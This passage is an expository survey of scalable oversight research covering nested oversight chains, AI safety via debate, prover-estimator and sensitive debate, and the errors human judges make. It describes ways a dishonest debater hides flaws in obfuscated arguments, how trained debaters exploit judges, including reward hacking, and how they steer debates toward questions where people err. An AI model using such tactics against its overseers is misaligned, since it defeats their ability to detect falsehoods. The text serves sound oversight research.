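With one step in the even game, D is 400 and the overseer has about a 9% chance of winning. With two steps, D is 200 and the chance at each step rises to 24%, but the chance of winning both is only 5.8%. With one step in the favourable game, the overseer's advantage exactly offsets the gap of 400, so the chance of winning is 50%. With two steps, each overseer is 200 points ahead and has a 76% chance of winning, so the chance of winning both is about 57.7%. A third step raises the chance at each step to 82%, but all three steps must be won.

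Intermediate models therefore help only when the game already favours the overseer, and only up to a limited number of steps. Engels and colleagues prove that, with these slopes, the best number of steps for a gap of 400 approaches 2.3 as the game becomes extremely favourable to the overseer.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. In a series of reviews, shared mistakes are harmful because an error survives only if every reviewer misses it. But a nested chain fails if any step fails, so failures do less damage when they coincide. With two steps that each have a 76% chance of success, the overall chance could range from 52%, if the failures never coincide, to 76%, if they always do. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors grow or shrink.

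They also measured how language models perform in real games. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, acting as the overseer, picks one. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer. More capable models played both roles better, but the villagers' skill rose faster with capability.

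Both trends favour the overseer, but even with the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success across a gap of 400 points was only 51.7% for Debate and 13.5% for Mafia. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Both figures fall for larger gaps. They are also projections, since Engels and colleagues measured single steps but never ran a whole chain.

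### Debate as a recursive check

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than people. They suggested training two models against each other. The models take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information.

The recursion comes from letting one debater choose which part of the other's argument to examine. Suppose a model submits a large change to a program, and its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes only the step that calls a code library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the change.

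If an argument has 1,024 steps and each round halves the disputed part, ten rounds narrow the dispute to a single step. Irving and colleagues showed that with enough rounds, a judge with limited time could reach correct verdicts on every problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an impossibly long time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that this result doesn't settle what a person could train a model to do. A judge may recognise the winning argument even if training never leads a model to find it.

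### Flaws that neither debater can find

The proof by Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates in which people with ordinary limits played both debaters and the judge, mostly on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

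For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can deny this result by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number. In the argument with 1,024 steps, an opponent who knows where the flaw is will reach it in ten rounds, while one who has to guess at every round has a one in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

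The judge can't simply reject every argument of this kind, because honest ones can look the same. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably sound, and the other says it contains a mistake but can't locate it. Barnes and Christiano started writing out two honest arguments, and each reached about 30 steps before it was half finished. If a judge were 99% sure of each of 60 independent steps, the whole argument would have only a 55% chance of being sound.

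They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would probably expose a flaw. The argument must be either short or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. Their objection applies to other methods that split a hard question into smaller ones. It also means later levels needn't be easier, because an easy question can break down into subquestions that neither debater can answer.

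### The prover-estimator reply

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The first debater, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims. The second, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she is right, and its size depends on how far off Bob was.

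Suppose Alice's conclusion needs 100 subclaims to be true, and both debaters know that one is false but not which one. Bob can give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and still reject the conclusion. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says that 99% is too low, she gains one point 99% of the time and loses 99 points 1% of the time, which averages to zero. Hiding the flaw from Bob earns her nothing because she doesn't know where it is either.

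The full protocol repeats this over several rounds, with larger rewards in later rounds and a human judgement at the end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward and needs only moderately more computing power than she uses. The proof builds this strategy with a procedure that uses the true answers, so it shows that the strategy exists but not whether training would find it.

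Some honest arguments also fail under these rules. If all 100 subclaims are true, a dishonest Bob can still give each a 99% chance of being true and reject the conclusion. Alice can show only that one estimate is off by one percentage point, which is too little to outweigh being wrong about the conclusion. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all 100 subclaims has a ρ of 100.

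Arguments from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. For example, if the claim is that most studies support a drug and two thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. Bob can't reject the conclusion without being off by about 25 points on some supporting study, and an honest Alice can exploit that. If only 50 of 99 studies supported the drug, one mistake would overturn the claim, and ρ would be 50.

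Many mathematical proofs fail if one step is wrong, and judges often have good reason to distrust arguments of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check the mathematical parts, leaving debate for claims that depend on human judgement. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. The researchers had to correct their definition of stability after three of them found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

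Four of the same researchers later simplified the rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can now win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to mistakes. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, and the debate continues there. If Alice falsely says that two thirds of the studies support the drug, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as support don't support it, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking one of those. The new guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

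Greater depth still requires many more debates. If every level has a ρ of 4, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim may be only 1 in 64 after three levels and 1 in 1,024 after five. For a 95% chance of exposing the lie, the developer might need about 190 debates at a depth of three and nearly 3,100 at a depth of five. That is far less work than checking every branch of an argument with 99 subclaims at each level. But Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this exponential growth if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only people's answers to questions.

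### When the final judge is wrong

These proofs treat the human judgement at the end as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops this assumption. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and the user has to supply both rates.

Real judges are often wrong even after a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one true and one false. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single model argued for one statement, which could be false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could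 easily be due to chance.

Debate clearly helped, but the judges were still wrong 42% of the time on questions with two options. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence or another measure, can do better. In the most successful arrangement, weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed a question, judges who began in a correct minority gave way more often than those who began in a mistaken one. In diverse panels, judges in a mistaken minority gave way more often.

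Training adds another difficulty, because the debaters learn what persuades the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate made models less likely to earn high scores without doing what the scoring was meant to reward. But the debaters learned to exploit the judge unless the researchers restricted them. Word limits prevented this, but they may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. The judge and the debaters were similar models, so the result may not apply to people judging a much stronger AI.

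Asking several judges doesn't remove the errors they share, such as those caused by the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues observed. In the running example, a debater who knows that judges favour long answers can steer each debate towards a final question where the longer answer is wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, proposes a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob may overwrite the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a share ε of the total. In theory, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many human errors.

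The total could mean all the questions people ordinarily meet or all the questions that debates end on. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could steer most of their debates into that 1%. The developer can see which questions the debates end on, but would still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly. The rule can also reject true claims. If all the questions that bear on a claim make up less than ε of the total, Bob can overwrite every one of them, and Alice cannot win.

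A commenter on the proposal asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers to compare against. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. That would show how cautious the system can be while still being useful, but not how often people are wrong.
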